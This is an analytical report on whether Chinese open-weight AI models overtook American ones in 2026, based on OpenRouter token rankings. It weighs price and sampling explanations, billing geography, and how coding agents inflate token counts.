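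Most of the other evidence on adoption comes from three companies. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI. Lv had already cited this case in March as proof of Chinese models' global influence.

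OpenRouter's data could understate the spread of Chinese models by missing this kind of use, since a company that runs a model on rented servers doesn't need a router. But this use may not amount to many tokens. If each of Airbnb's 330,000 daily tasks took one request of the average size on OpenRouter, the total would be about 15 billion tokens a week, or roughly 0.1% of the platform's traffic in the crossover week. Airbnb and DoorDash also told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out, spending figures can be a poor measure of how widely companies use the models.

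Chinese commentators dispute the chairmen's motives but not the trend. Experts interviewed for Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the investigation political and attributed it to fear of the "rising adoption of Chinese AI models in the US". This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because both sides have a reason to stress how far the models have spread. Chinese state media can present the spread as a national success, and the chairmen want Congress to fund American open-weight models and restrict Chinese ones.

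The chairmen also make a more modest claim than "overtook". They find that Chinese open-weight models are "already widely used across the American economy" but that much of this use is "hard to track". They say only that Beijing "is now seeking" global market share.

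## The case that the figures show cheap developer traffic, not the world market

Critics of the worldwide claim make two different objections, sometimes in the same article. The first, the price reading, is that developers did move a lot of work to Chinese models, but only because the models were good enough for routine jobs and cost far less. The second, the sample reading, is that traffic through a routing service cannot be used to measure anyone's share of the world market, whatever the cause of that traffic.

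### The price reading

Cheng (2026) wrote in *China's cheap AI flood*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, that "price, not capability, is driving the shift." This could be true even if Chinese models don't match the best American ones. Much of the work that programs send to language models is routine, such as sorting support messages or pulling dates out of documents, and past a certain quality a better model adds little. An agent repeats such steps so often that even small differences in token price matter. Developers therefore keep an expensive model for hard problems and use a cheap one for high-volume work, which is mostly what a ranking by tokens reflects.

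One developer's budget shows how much shares of token use and spending can differ. Terry Zhang, who works in Hong Kong, told the Financial Times in March of spending about $50 a day on Moonshot's Kimi, a Chinese model, for roughly 80% of the work and keeping Claude for more complex tasks. Parekh's *AI: Add AI Tokens to US vs China AI metrics race* quotes Zhang's estimate that using Claude alone would cost about $900 a day. If cost rises in proportion to work, the 20% left on Claude costs about $180 a day. The American model would then account for a fifth of Zhang's work but more than three-quarters of the spending.

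In the blog post *China's AI Models Just Overtook the US in Usage*, Falcao calls the shift real but "mostly a story about price" and recommends much the same division of work. Victor Su-Ortiz, who markets the Chinese company MiniMax's models abroad, similarly said that many repetitive tasks suit a model with a "much lower cost per token", according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

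Cheng's best evidence comes from July, when Tencent and the American chipmaker Nvidia both offered new models free of charge. Usage shifted toward free models, and total token volume rose about 150% in a week. Since one of the two models was American, users were evidently attracted by the price rather than the country of origin. If the 150% refers to the whole platform, about 60% of the second week's traffic was additional, because switching between models would have left the total roughly unchanged. A free model can therefore rise in the ranking without drawing much usage from other models.

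But price does not explain the timing of the crossover. In December, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2025) noted that open models were already 10 to 100 times cheaper than proprietary ones, yet their market share had stayed around 22–25% for a year, apart from a brief rise to 35%. Tunguz took this as a sign that demand responded little to differences in price. Something else must have changed by February. The most likely candidates are the quality of the new Chinese models and the spread of agents, which made token prices matter more.

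The cheapest model was not the most used either. DeepSeek V3.2 cost less than MiniMax M2.5 but had only about a quarter of its volume on February 22, although a free promotion had helped M2.5. Cheng concedes part of this point in the one-page summary from Sinolytics: "If the model is good enough, more for less wins." Capability determines which models developers will consider, and price then determines which of those they use most, so "price, not capability" is too strong.

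GLM-5's history fits this account. Its maker, Z.ai, could not handle the surge in demand in February, and DigitalToday reports that the company apologized for disruptions and raised the model's price. The higher price may have contributed to GLM-5's later fall in the ranking, but the disruptions and Z.ai's own faster variant of the model may also have contributed.

Critics also disagree about whether Chinese models are cheaper in practice. Asia Times reported in August that, according to analysts, many enterprises pay more for Chinese models once they count all the tokens needed to finish a task. But PixelMind AI, summarizing CNBC's reporting, says that running one standard set of tests cost about $4,811 on Claude and $1,071 on DeepSeek. That gap is large, though much narrower than the gap in list prices for output tokens. The test costs include failed attempts, so they don't refute the analysts'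 claim about the cost of finishing a task.

If the analysts are even partly right, the Chinese totals include many tokens that did not improve the results. Falcao describes an extreme case in which GLM-5.2, a later Z.ai model, generated about ten times as much intermediate reasoning as another model to reach comparable results.

### The sample reading

Critics questioned OpenRouter's sample before most of the headlines about its rankings appeared. On February 18, three days after the crossover week ended, TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, described the rankings as "unrepresentative of broader market adoption". Developers who want a proprietary model can buy it directly from its maker, so a routing service attracts a disproportionate number of people who want open ones. Consumer products bypass the service. According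 to the summary, the AI-written answers in Google's search results are probably the largest single use of language models in the world.

OpenRouter's size does not solve this problem. Suppose 2% of all Chinese-model use and 1% of all American-model use passed through the platform. Chinese models would then look twice as strong there, relative to American ones, as they are worldwide. The Chinese companies' lead of 1.4 to 1 in CodeSOTA's count would correspond to an American lead of about the same size worldwide. More traffic would make the 1.4 more precise, but the worldwide comparison also depends on the two percentages, which more traffic would not reveal.

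TBPN Digest overstates the case in places. It gives no source for its estimate that OpenRouter handles 1–2% of the world's tokens. It also says major labs "do not publish inference through OpenRouter", meaning they do not run their models for its customers, but OpenRouter sells access to Claude and Gemini, and American models led its ranking in January.

The objection also does not easily explain why Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter in February. The platform presumably attracted users of open models in 2025 too, but closed models from outside China still had most of its tokens. A constant bias can distort the size of a lead, but it cannot move the lead from one country to another unless the mix of customers also changes. Such a change is possible, since the platform was gaining users quickly and free models may have attracted a different kind of user.

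OpenRouter also misses traffic that is not American. According to *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, on the Mozilla.ai blog, many small models run on ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards, outside any managed service. OpenRouter also records very little of the use inside China, which Yang estimates at many times the platform's total. If the February figures are unrepresentative, OpenRouter's data therefore leave open whether American models were still ahead worldwide.

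### Where the two readings conflict

Cheng names price as the cause, but adds that OpenRouter's users lean toward independent developers and cost-sensitive startups, so the data do not fully represent the corporate market. The two claims fit together well as descriptions of February, because cost-sensitive users will respond strongly to a cheap model.

The two explanations lead to different predictions for the wider market. If low prices drew the traffic to Chinese models, other buyers have the same reason to switch, and OpenRouter gives an early view of the market. But if OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price, a bank could see the same prices and stay with its American supplier for years.

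The pressure on prices seems to have reached well beyond OpenRouter. By August, OpenAI had announced an 80% price cut for one model, and Anthropic had launched a model at half the price of its most capable one. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes this as a fight to keep customers who were switching to Chinese rivals. The two companies are unlikely to have done this just to compete on one routing service. But OpenAI made its cut on its cheapest model, so it may have been trying to attract the same kind of price-conscious developer who uses OpenRouter.

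PixelMind AI reports that Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of the data company Databricks, sees a similar pattern among large customers. He describes companies that use a cheap Chinese model by default and turn to OpenAI or Anthropic for a small part of the work.

Cheng reports, however, that Airbnb told CNBC its AI activity "primarily runs on U.S.-native models". The company had a political reason to play down its use of Chinese models, and Cheng suspects that firms distinguish between using Chinese technology and "being seen to use it". Will Liang, who runs a technology consultancy in Sydney, told the Financial Times that governments and regulated industries face particular obstacles because regulators ask where a model processes data and under whose laws.

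The order of events favors a middle position, in which the February figures were a reasonable early sign of where demand was going but a poor measure of demand at the time. In late August, six months after the crossover, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that enterprises "are starting to look beyond America for their AI needs". If large companies were only starting then, OpenRouter's customers had moved well before them.

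### When Western outlets reported the crossover

Most well-known Western outlets waited until the summer to cover the figures, but some reported them earlier. Gülen covered them for the trade press on February 25. The Financial Times reported on March 26 that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in token consumption "according to OpenRouter data". It explained the change mainly by price, and it cautioned that OpenRouter accounts for "only a fraction of the global model consumption" but that such data are scarce elsewhere. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026), a long Fortune article on Chinese AI published on April 12, mentioned the crossover in one sentence and limited the claim to OpenRouter.

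Reuters, Bloomberg, CNBC and Axios do not appear to have reported the crossover in February or March. CNBC had covered the subject by May, and any coverage by the others came in July. There was also little early criticism beyond the talk show and the caution in the Financial Times, and no analyst seems to have published a detailed rebuttal soon after the first headlines.

By July, reporters were writing less about one country overtaking another and more about American companies trying to cut their AI bills. CNBC's main figure was the share of American companies' tokens that went to Chinese models, which had been above 30% every week since February 8. Quartz (2026) repeated the figure on July 7. Later that month, Bloomberg put the share at roughly 60%, according to eWeek. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) warned on July 18 that cheap Chinese models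 could turn America's best models into "expensive niche products". The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model that week probably did more to attract attention than anything in the February data.

Western reports also omitted qualifications. Human Progress quotes CNBC's original text, which refers to tokens used by American companies. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* presents the same numbers as a share of all OpenRouter traffic. This error understated Chinese models' share, which was more than half of all tokens in CodeSOTA's spring count. Falcao, though skeptical of token counts, makes the opposite error by writing that cheap models grew from 1.2% to 30% of "global usage". Those percentages match the ones that Aubakirova and colleagues found for Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter alone.

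The Chinese outlet Yicai has also raised both objections, so the disagreement does not follow national lines. In March, Yicai had published Lv's report of Chinese models "dominating global usage". On November 23, in an article on the Chinese lead, it reported that OpenRouter's data leave out model makers' own APIs, cloud platforms, companies' own servers, consumer apps and web products, so the figures "cannot be directly equated with global market share". Yicai also acknowledged in that article that foreign models remain highly competitive when customers pay for high-value tasks, so Chinese companies have trouble turning their traffic into income.

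### The disputed questions

Five questions of fact separate these readings from each other and from the worldwide claim:

1. **Who sends the traffic?** The sample objection is strongest if most users are independent developers and small startups. A large share of established companies would weaken it.
2. **What work do they send?** Agents and repetitive coding jobs can produce huge token counts from few customers, in which case a lead in tokens says little about how many people prefer a model.
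3. **What do they pay?** If American models still take most of the money, developers are probably using Chinese models for cheaper work, as the price reading implies. Free variants matter here too.
4. **Did the lead last?** A lead that disappeared when free offers ended would look like the result of promotions. One that survived them, and survived American price cuts, would be harder to dismiss.
5. **How much of the world's AI use does OpenRouter see?** This includes how much it misses on each side, since a small sample can still be a fair one.

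## Who sends traffic through OpenRouter

Aubakirova and colleagues found that in 2025 accounts billed in the United States sent nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens, while accounts billed in China sent 6%. This suggests that the February figures don't mainly reflect Chinese developers using Chinese models.

| Billing country | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| United States | 47.17% |
| Singapore | 9.21% |
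| Germany | 7.51% |
| China | 6.01% |
| South Korea | 2.88% |
| Netherlands | 2.65% |
| United Kingdom | 2.52% |
| Canada | 1.90% |
| Japan | 1.77% |
| India | 1.62% |
| More than 60 other countries | 16.76% |

These data end in November 2025, more than two months before the crossover. Weekly traffic roughly doubled in between, so new customers could have changed the geographic mix. Asia's share of spending had already risen from about 13% at the start of the study to about 31% at the end. The table seems to be the latest of its kind, because OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026*, which covers the following twelve months, has no chapter on geography.

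The study's tables also disagree slightly. A table of continents gives North America 47.22% of tokens, but the United States and Canada alone add up to 49.07%. The gap is almost exactly Canada's share, so one of the calculations may have misclassified Canada. The geography section of a January 2026 version of the study omits both tables. An error of two percentage points would not change the comparison with China, but it is a reason not to rely on the decimals.

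The language of the prompts also suggests that most traffic comes from outside China, though language is a poor guide to location. English accounted for 82.87% of tokens and Simplified Chinese for 4.95%, followed by Russian (2.47%), Spanish (1.43%) and Thai (1.03%). The United States, Britain, Canada and all of Oceania sent less than 53% of the tokens, so much of the English came from other countries. Programming languages use English words, and many coding tools add their own English instructions to each request, so a programmer in Shanghai could easily send prompts that count as English.

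Most OpenRouter account holders are probably developers, which is how supporters of the worldwide claim usually describe its users, but the people typing the prompts are often customers of the developers' apps. In 2025, roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of the tokens sent to DeepSeek, then the most used maker of open-weight models on the platform. Aubakirova and colleagues also think a free offer of an xAI model through consumer apps brought in many people who were not developers.

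### Singapore and other billing addresses

Billing addresses don't always match where people use the models, because some accounts belong to resellers and some company accounts cover several countries. An American app's tokens also count as American usage even if most of its users are abroad.

Singapore is the most puzzling entry in the table. It has about six million people, yet its accounts sent about a fifth as many tokens as American accounts, or roughly eleven times as many per person. Some of this traffic could come from local startups and the regional headquarters of foreign companies, and some from Chinese companies that pay through subsidiaries or bank accounts in Singapore. VPNs, which disguise a user's internet location, would not explain the figure by themselves, because the study did not use internet addresses.

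A few large customers could account for much of Singapore's share. OpenRouter puts its total for December 2024 to November 2025 at 127 trillion tokens. Singapore's share of that would be about 12 trillion, or 225 billion a week, which is half of what the free variant of Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Flash handled in one week of January. A single account can be large enough to shift OpenRouter's figures. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute a visible jump in the use of outside tools in May 2025 largely to one account.

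The language figures only loosely limit how much traffic could come from Chinese-speaking users. Even if every prompt in Simplified Chinese came from an account billed in China or Singapore, they would make up at most a third of the two countries' tokens. The rest could include a lot of English-language coding by Chinese companies.

Chinese companies also have a particular reason to use a foreign account. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, whereas anyone there can buy DeepSeek's or MiniMax's directly. A Chinese company that pays through Singapore may well be doing so to use Claude or GPT, in which case its tokens count toward the total for American models.

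### How much of the lead could have come from China

Chinese users could have accounted for the February lead even if most of the traffic came from outside China, because the lead was small compared with the platform's total traffic. The country table gives a rough upper limit on their effect if we assume that all of Singapore's accounts were Chinese and that every token billed to China or Singapore went to a Chinese model in the top nine. The two countries had 15.22% of the platform's tokens in 2025. At the same share, they would have sent 2.12 trillion of the 13.95 trillion tokens the platform handled in the week of February 16 to 22.

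Without those tokens, the Chinese total for the week falls from 5.16 trillion to 3.04 trillion, against 2.7 trillion for the American models, and the Chinese lead shrinks from 2.46 trillion to 0.34 trillion. Hong Kong was not among the top ten billing locations, so its share was at most India's 1.62%. Subtracting that much as well would leave a Chinese lead of about 0.1 trillion.

The smaller lead in the crossover week disappears under the same calculation. The table shows the calculation, in trillions of tokens, for each week that has a platform total.

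| Week (2026) | Chinese tally | Billed to China and Singapore, at 15.22% | Chinese tally without them | American tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 9–15 | 4.12 | 1.84 | 2.28 | 2.94 |
| February 16–22 | 5.16 | 2.12 | 3.04 | 2.7 |
| March 9–15 | 4.69 | 2.57 | 2.12 | 3.29 |
| March 16–22 | 7.36 | 3.10 | 4.26 | 2.95 or 3.54 |
| March 23–29 | 9.86 | 3.45 | 6.41 | 3.01 |
| March 30–April 5 | 12.96 | 4.11 | 8.85 | 3.03 |

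The Singapore question hardly matters from mid-March on. By the week of March 30, accounts in China and Singapore could explain Chinese models' lead only if they produced about 37% of the platform's traffic and sent all of it to those models.

For February, the answer depends on the assumptions. The least realistic is that these accounts used only Chinese models, so removing them takes nothing away from the American total. Some of these customers must have used American models too. If all their tokens went to the Chinese and American models in the top nine, removing them would erase the Chinese lead in the crossover week only if more than 82% of those tokens went to the Chinese models. If they chose models in the same proportions as everyone else, removing them would only cut that lead from 1.18 trillion tokens to 1 trillion.

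Other assumptions could make the limit too low. The two countries' share may have grown since 2025, as Asia's share of spending did. A share of 17.6% would erase the lead of February 16 to 22 as well. Chinese companies may also pay through the United States or Japan, and the calculation doesn't include those payments. The platform totals for the two February weeks probably match the right weeks, but this isn't certain.

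I would not rely on the exact figures, but users in China probably did not cause the crossover. To do so, they would have had to favor Chinese models much more heavily than other customers did, and they may have used OpenRouter mainly to get access to American models.

### American companies

Data on American customers give a more direct and more recent test. According to the CNBC passage that Human Progress quotes, American companies have sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since February 8, with a peak of 46%. From January to June 2025 the share had been only 4.5%, and its average for the year leading up to the recent rise was 11%.

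The 11% average must cover the twelve months before February 8, because five months above 30% would alone have pushed a later twelve-month average past 11%. If the 11% is a simple average over time, the share was about 15% between July 2025 and early February 2026. The companies' use of Chinese models had therefore been growing for months before it roughly doubled around the time of the crossover.

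Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a short item from July 20, put Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens at a record 58%, three times the mid-January level, which implies about 19% then. It also reported that American companies first sent more tokens to Chinese models than to American ones in March, so they were still using American models more during the February crossover. This fits the estimate from CodeSOTA's company shares that American models were probably still ahead in February once lower-ranked models are counted.

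These later figures are not fully consistent. Wallstreetcn calls 58% a record but adds that the share had briefly reached 63% in the first week of July, a figure eWeek attributes to GuruFocus, a financial data site. The 58% may be an average over several weeks and the 63% a single week. CNBC's maximum of 46%, published on about July 7, is well below both. Its data may have ended in June, but then the share would have risen by at least 17 points very quickly. Different definitions of an American company could also explain part of the gap.

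None of these reports defines what counts as an American company. OpenRouter probably supplied the data, since Quartz reports that CNBC also interviewed Justin Summerville, an analyst there. OpenRouter most likely classified companies by billing location, as in the 2025 study. In that case, an American company is a business account with an American billing address. The count would include a Chinese company's American subsidiary and an American app whose users are mostly abroad, but it would miss an American company that pays through Ireland. It is also unclear how OpenRouter distinguishes a company from a programmer working alone.

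Even with these uncertainties, the American figures are strong evidence that Chinese users were not the only reason Chinese models rose. If accounts in the United States still sent 47% of the traffic in the crossover week, and individuals made the same choices as companies, American accounts sent at least 1.7 trillion tokens to Chinese models. That is nearly as much as the 1.84 trillion that China and Singapore could have contributed under the extreme assumptions above.

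It is less clear what kinds of companies these are. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* (Park, 2026) calls their traffic "enterprise token volume", which suggests large corporations, but the CNBC passage refers only to "U.S. companies". The examples in Quartz's summary are smaller technology firms. Lindy, an AI startup, moved all its Claude requests to DeepSeek in June. At LaunchLemonade, which runs an agent platform for regulated industries, GLM-5.2 became one of the five most used models. Neither example shows that the requests went through OpenRouter, but Lindy's switch shows that a single decision can move all of a company's Claude traffic at once.

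Figures from Vercel, an American company that also gives developers access to many models, suggest that interest in GLM-5.2 extended beyond a few heavy users. In the model's first full week on Vercel, daily tokens grew about 27-fold and the number of customers using it grew about 80-fold. The average customer was therefore using about a third as many tokens as at launch, so most of the growth came from new customers. However, usage at launch is a low starting point, and many of the new customers may only have been trying the model.

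American companies also have a particular reason to use a routing service for Chinese models. According to Quartz, many developers worry about sending data to Z.ai, which the Commerce Department placed on a trade blacklist in 2025. They can avoid sending it there directly by running the model themselves or going through an intermediary. Buyers of Claude have no such reason to use an intermediary, so the 58% is probably higher than Chinese models' share of American companies' total AI use.

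Spending data from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, show that these customers are unusual. According to Nolan, only 6.1% of the businesses on Ramp that paid for AI in July 2026 were paying for a platform that serves models from many makers, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses either.

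## How coding and agent work raises token counts

A customer's token use depends heavily on the kind of work. An agent can use as many tokens on one programming task as people use on thousands of short chat questions, so the spread of agents and coding tools on OpenRouter in early 2026 could have changed the ranking even if few customers had changed their minds about which models were best.

### Why agents use so many tokens

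A language model doesn't retain earlier requests. When an agent fixes a bug, it sends the task to the model, and the model outputs a request for a file. The agent then has to send the file's contents along with the original instructions and everything that has happened since. At the next step it sends all of this again, with the newest result added.

Suppose the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds d more. The model reads P tokens at the first step, P + d at the second, and P + (n − 1)d at step n. The prompt tokens for the whole session add up to:

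nP + dn(n − 1)/2

The first term counts the starting prompt, which the agent sends n times. The second counts the growing history, and it rises roughly with the square of the number of steps. If P is 10,000, d is 1,000 and the agent takes 40 steps, the terms are 400,000 and 780,000, which add up to 1.18 million prompt tokens. About 2,000 short chat questions of 600 tokens each would use the same number. The conversation is 49,000 tokens long at the last step, so the total is about 24 times the length of the text. With 80 steps, the total would be 3.96 million.

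*Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (Ding, Zhu and Liu, 2025) gives a similar sum for Cline, a coding agent that many OpenRouter customers use.

Real sessions can be much larger than this example. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports on logs collected over about eight months from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The conversation typically grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens a step, and the average call to a model had about 154,000 input tokens. Input totaled 54.9 billion tokens and output 0.19 billion. The logs come from the researchers' own circle, and a few very long sessions account for much of the total. The formula also overstates token counts for some long sessions, because agents sometimes replace the history with a summary when it gets too long, as happened in about a tenth of these sessions.

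In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 500 software problems, with four attempts at each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a typical multi-turn chat about code. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem, on average, than OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi K2 also had the lowest accuracy. In the more expensive attempts, the agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

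A developer who moved identical work from GPT-5 to Kimi K2 would therefore have added more tokens to the Chinese total than they removed from the American one. Claude, an American model, also used more tokens than GPT-5 for the same work, so this isn't a general difference between the two countries' models. These models are also older than the ones that led the ranking in February.

Token counts also depend on the program around the model. ClawBeat's *Aider, Claude Code, and OpenClaw ran an identical model* (2026), an automated summary of an article in The New Stack, reports a 70-fold difference in tokens between three agents that used the same model for the same task. The summary doesn't describe the task, so the size of the gap may be unusual. But *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), which reviews several studies, also concludes that token use depends on the model, the surrounding program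 and the programming language, and only weakly on how hard experts think the task is.

### Tokens read from a cache

Providers cache most of the repeated text so the model doesn't have to process it again at each step, and they usually charge about a tenth of the normal input price for it. If OpenRouter left cached tokens out of its ranking, agents would have much less effect on the totals.

OpenRouter almost certainly counts cached tokens in full. Its ranking adds prompt and completion tokens, and its *Usage Accounting* page lists cached tokens as part of the prompt count. An example request on that page has 194 prompt tokens, 100 of them written to the cache, and 2 completion tokens, for a total of 196. The request reads no tokens from the cache, but the page lists such tokens in the same breakdown.

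Data on Kilo Code, a coding agent, support this reading. CodeSOTA's *Kilo Code* (2026) lists 8.08 trillion tokens and 98.5 million requests over 30 days in August, or about 82,000 tokens per request. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, calls averaged only about 6,600 uncached input tokens. Kilo Code could hardly have reached 82,000 tokens per request unless OpenRouter counted cached text.

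Cached text made up 95.7% of the input in those developers' logs. Without it, their total would fall from 55.1 billion tokens to about 2.5 billion.

### Coding and role-play in 2025

Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by late November. The 11% figure is less certain, because OpenRouter's subject labels became consistent only in May. The average prompt also grew, from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025. Programming caused most of that growth. Its prompts often exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts for other work stayed short and grew little.

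Aubakirova and colleagues also report that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general-purpose ones, so programming's share of requests was smaller than its half of the tokens. If the other half of the tokens came from prompts of general-purpose length, programming made up about 20–25% of requests.

In late 2025, role-play was the largest single use of Chinese open-weight models, with about 33% of their tokens. In role-play, a user chats with a fictional character or plays out a story. Programming and technology together made up 39%. Across all open-weight models, role-play had about 52% and programming 15–20%, so the Chinese models already had a larger share of their tokens going to technical work than their open-weight rivals did. Most coding tokens still went to closed models such as Claude.

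Role-play also repeats text, since the chat history goes to the model with every new message. But a person has to write each message, whereas an agent can take dozens of steps without anyone typing. An American lead in coding therefore meant many more tokens for American models, and Chinese models could gain many if some of that work moved to them.

### The applications behind the February traffic

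OpenRouter's own list of applications shows how quickly agents grew. The table gives tokens in billions per day for some of the largest.

| Application | Main use | Around January 2026 | February 22 | Early April | Mid-September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | General agent | not listed | 291 | 822 | 184 |
| Kilo Code | Coding agent | 46 | 142 | 302 | 483 |
| Cline | Coding agent | 19 | 52 | 97 | 405 |
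| Claude Code | Coding agent | 7 | 19 | 166 | 791 |
| Hermes Agent | General agent | not listed | not listed | 64 | 1,610 |
| Janitor AI | Role-play | 50 | 28 | not given | below top ten |

The April figures come from an analysis reported by Claw Times, a site about OpenClaw. The other figures come from stored copies of OpenRouter's rankings page, which do not state the period they cover, but the figures are almost certainly daily. At 291 billion tokens a day, OpenClaw would use about 2 trillion a week, or 15% of OpenRouter's traffic in the week of February 16. That is close to the 13% reported in *open source rising*, a newsletter from Andreessen Horowitz. If 291 billion were a weekly figure, OpenClaw's share would be only 2%.

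OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps. Its developers wrote the first code on November 25, 2025, according to Willison (2026), and by mid-February 196,000 people had starred it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Kilo Code works inside a programmer's code editor.

On February 22, eight of the top 20 applications on OpenRouter were known coding agents or were described as agents by their developers. Together they used about 590 billion tokens a day, roughly 30% of the platform's traffic. Agents' true share was probably higher, because the list includes only public applications that agree to tracking.

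A later estimate gives almost the same result. PPC Land's *agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as zapier traffic drops* (2026) reports that by August agents used nearly five times as many tokens as people did, and that agents' token use had grown about fourteenfold since February. OpenRouter handled at least 10 trillion tokens a day in August, so agents used about 8.3 trillion of them. Dividing by fourteen gives about 600 billion a day in February. The match may be partly luck, since PPC Land may define an agent differently.

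The new Chinese models arrived just as this demand was growing. Johnston and Incera (2026), in a research note for S&P Global, wrote that the February releases from MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot were quickly closing the gap with Western rivals in coding and agent work. Gülen attributed MiniMax M2.5's rise that month to coding. The new models' gains thus depended on both the demand from agents and the quality of the models.

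### How one application could move the ranking

If many users of a popular agent choose the same model, or keep the suggested one, that model can gain hundreds of billions of tokens a week. GPTProto, a company that sells access to AI models, read a16z's chart as showing that OpenClaw accounted for 6.7% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of February 2 and 13% in the crossover week. GPTProto's post confuses OpenClaw with Claude Code in places, but the 13% matches a16z's figure.

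At a 13% share, OpenClaw used about 1.57 trillion tokens in the crossover week, more than the Chinese lead of 1.18 trillion. If its users had sent 0.59 trillion of those tokens (38%) to American models in the top nine instead of Chinese ones, the lead would have disappeared, because each token moved lowers the Chinese total and raises the American one.

How much OpenClaw added to the lead depends on which models its users chose that week, and the evidence from before and after differs widely. *OpenClaw Platform Drives AI Model Usage to Record Highs* (James, 2026), a vendor's blog post, gives figures from February 3. Kimi K2.5 had 17.3 billion of OpenClaw's tokens, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had 13.6 billion, and Arcee's Trinity Large had 8.4 billion, so the two American models together had more than Kimi. In late 2026, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page listed eight Chinese models among the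 agent's ten most used. Those eight had 77% of its tokens for the month, and the two American models on the list had less than 5%.

OpenClaw added little or nothing to the Chinese lead if the crossover week resembled early February, but about 1.13 trillion tokens, nearly the whole lead, if it resembled late 2026. The true figure is probably in between. According to a16z, most of OpenClaw's traffic went to open-weight models, but these include American models such as Trinity.

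It isn't clear which model OpenClaw selected for new users in February, so these figures show usage but not necessarily the effect of a default. By late 2026 its users had tried 504 models through OpenRouter, so many were willing to switch models. OpenRouter's figures may also leave out a lot of Claude use. DoNews' *openclaw* page reports that Claude subscriptions covered OpenClaw until April 4, so subscribers had little reason to pay for the same model through OpenRouter.

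Kilo Code is a clearer case of an application steering its users. Kilo, the company behind it, made M2.5 free to all users for the model's first week, which included most of the crossover week. A free model in a coding tool works much like a default, since users have to pay for other models.

Even so, Kilo Code cannot account for most of M2.5's rise. On February 22, Kilo Code was using about 1 trillion tokens a week, while M2.5's total was 2.83 trillion. If all of Kilo Code's tokens had gone to M2.5, they would have made up only about 35% of that total. Kilo Code may have used more during the free week, but its volume was still rising afterward, to 180 billion tokens a day on February 25, while M2.5's was falling. Many Kilo Code users probably kept using the tool but switched to other models.

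Kilo Code's users also slightly favored Chinese models before M2.5 came out. On a usage page from about the start of February, Kilo listed the ten most used models in its "architect" mode, which is for planning. The four Chinese models had 55% of use, and the six American models had 44%. Kimi K2.5 led with 24%.

By early April, no single application could account for the whole Chinese lead. OpenClaw's 822 billion tokens a day come to about 5.8 trillion a week, while the Chinese lead among the top nine models was 9.9 trillion. Even if every OpenClaw token had gone to a Chinese model in the top nine, removing them would have left a lead of more than 4 trillion.

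### Requests compared with tokens

Counting requests instead of tokens reduces the advantage that long prompts give a model. Agents still raise the count, since a 40-step session counts as 40 requests. But in the earlier example, that session equals 2,000 chat questions by tokens and only 40 by requests.

In the week of October 19, 2026, Chinese and American companies had nearly equal shares of requests on OpenRouter. On its chart of requests by company, five Chinese companies together had about 46%: DeepSeek (26.5%), Z.ai (10.7%), Alibaba's Qwen (4.7%), MiniMax (2.0%) and Tencent (1.8%). OpenAI had 18.5%, Anthropic had 5.5%, and an unnamed company in second place had 20.1%. If that company is Google, the American total is about 44%.

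The second company is most likely Google, because Google is missing from the rest of the list and its smaller models suit short, frequent requests. The other possibility is Typesafe, which is also missing. Two of Typesafe's models had 862 million requests in the chart's 10,000-token bracket alone, slightly more than the four DeepSeek models named there. If the second company is Typesafe, OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 24%, and Google's share is counted among the smaller companies.

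The token tally for the same week looks very different. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 93.54 trillion tokens for Chinese models in the top nine and nearly 22.5 trillion for American ones, a ratio of more than 4 to 1. But this tally covers only nine models, while the earlier figures cover whole companies. Models outside the top nine accounted for 72 trillion of the platform's 188 trillion tokens.

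If those 72 trillion tokens split as estimated for early April, the Chinese lead would shrink to about 1.5 to 1. Most of the apparent difference between tokens and requests would then come from the nine-model limit, and the rest from longer requests to Chinese models. The April split may not hold for October, but even if every unassigned token had gone to an American model, the two countries would only have been about level.

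No similar comparison is available for February, because OpenRouter's Market Share chart measured tokens at the time. In the crossover week, the Chinese models in the top nine had 1.4 times as many tokens as the American ones. The American models still handled more requests if the average request to the Chinese models used over 40% more tokens than the average request to the American ones. That is plausible, given how much of the new traffic came from agents, but the available data are not enough to confirm it.

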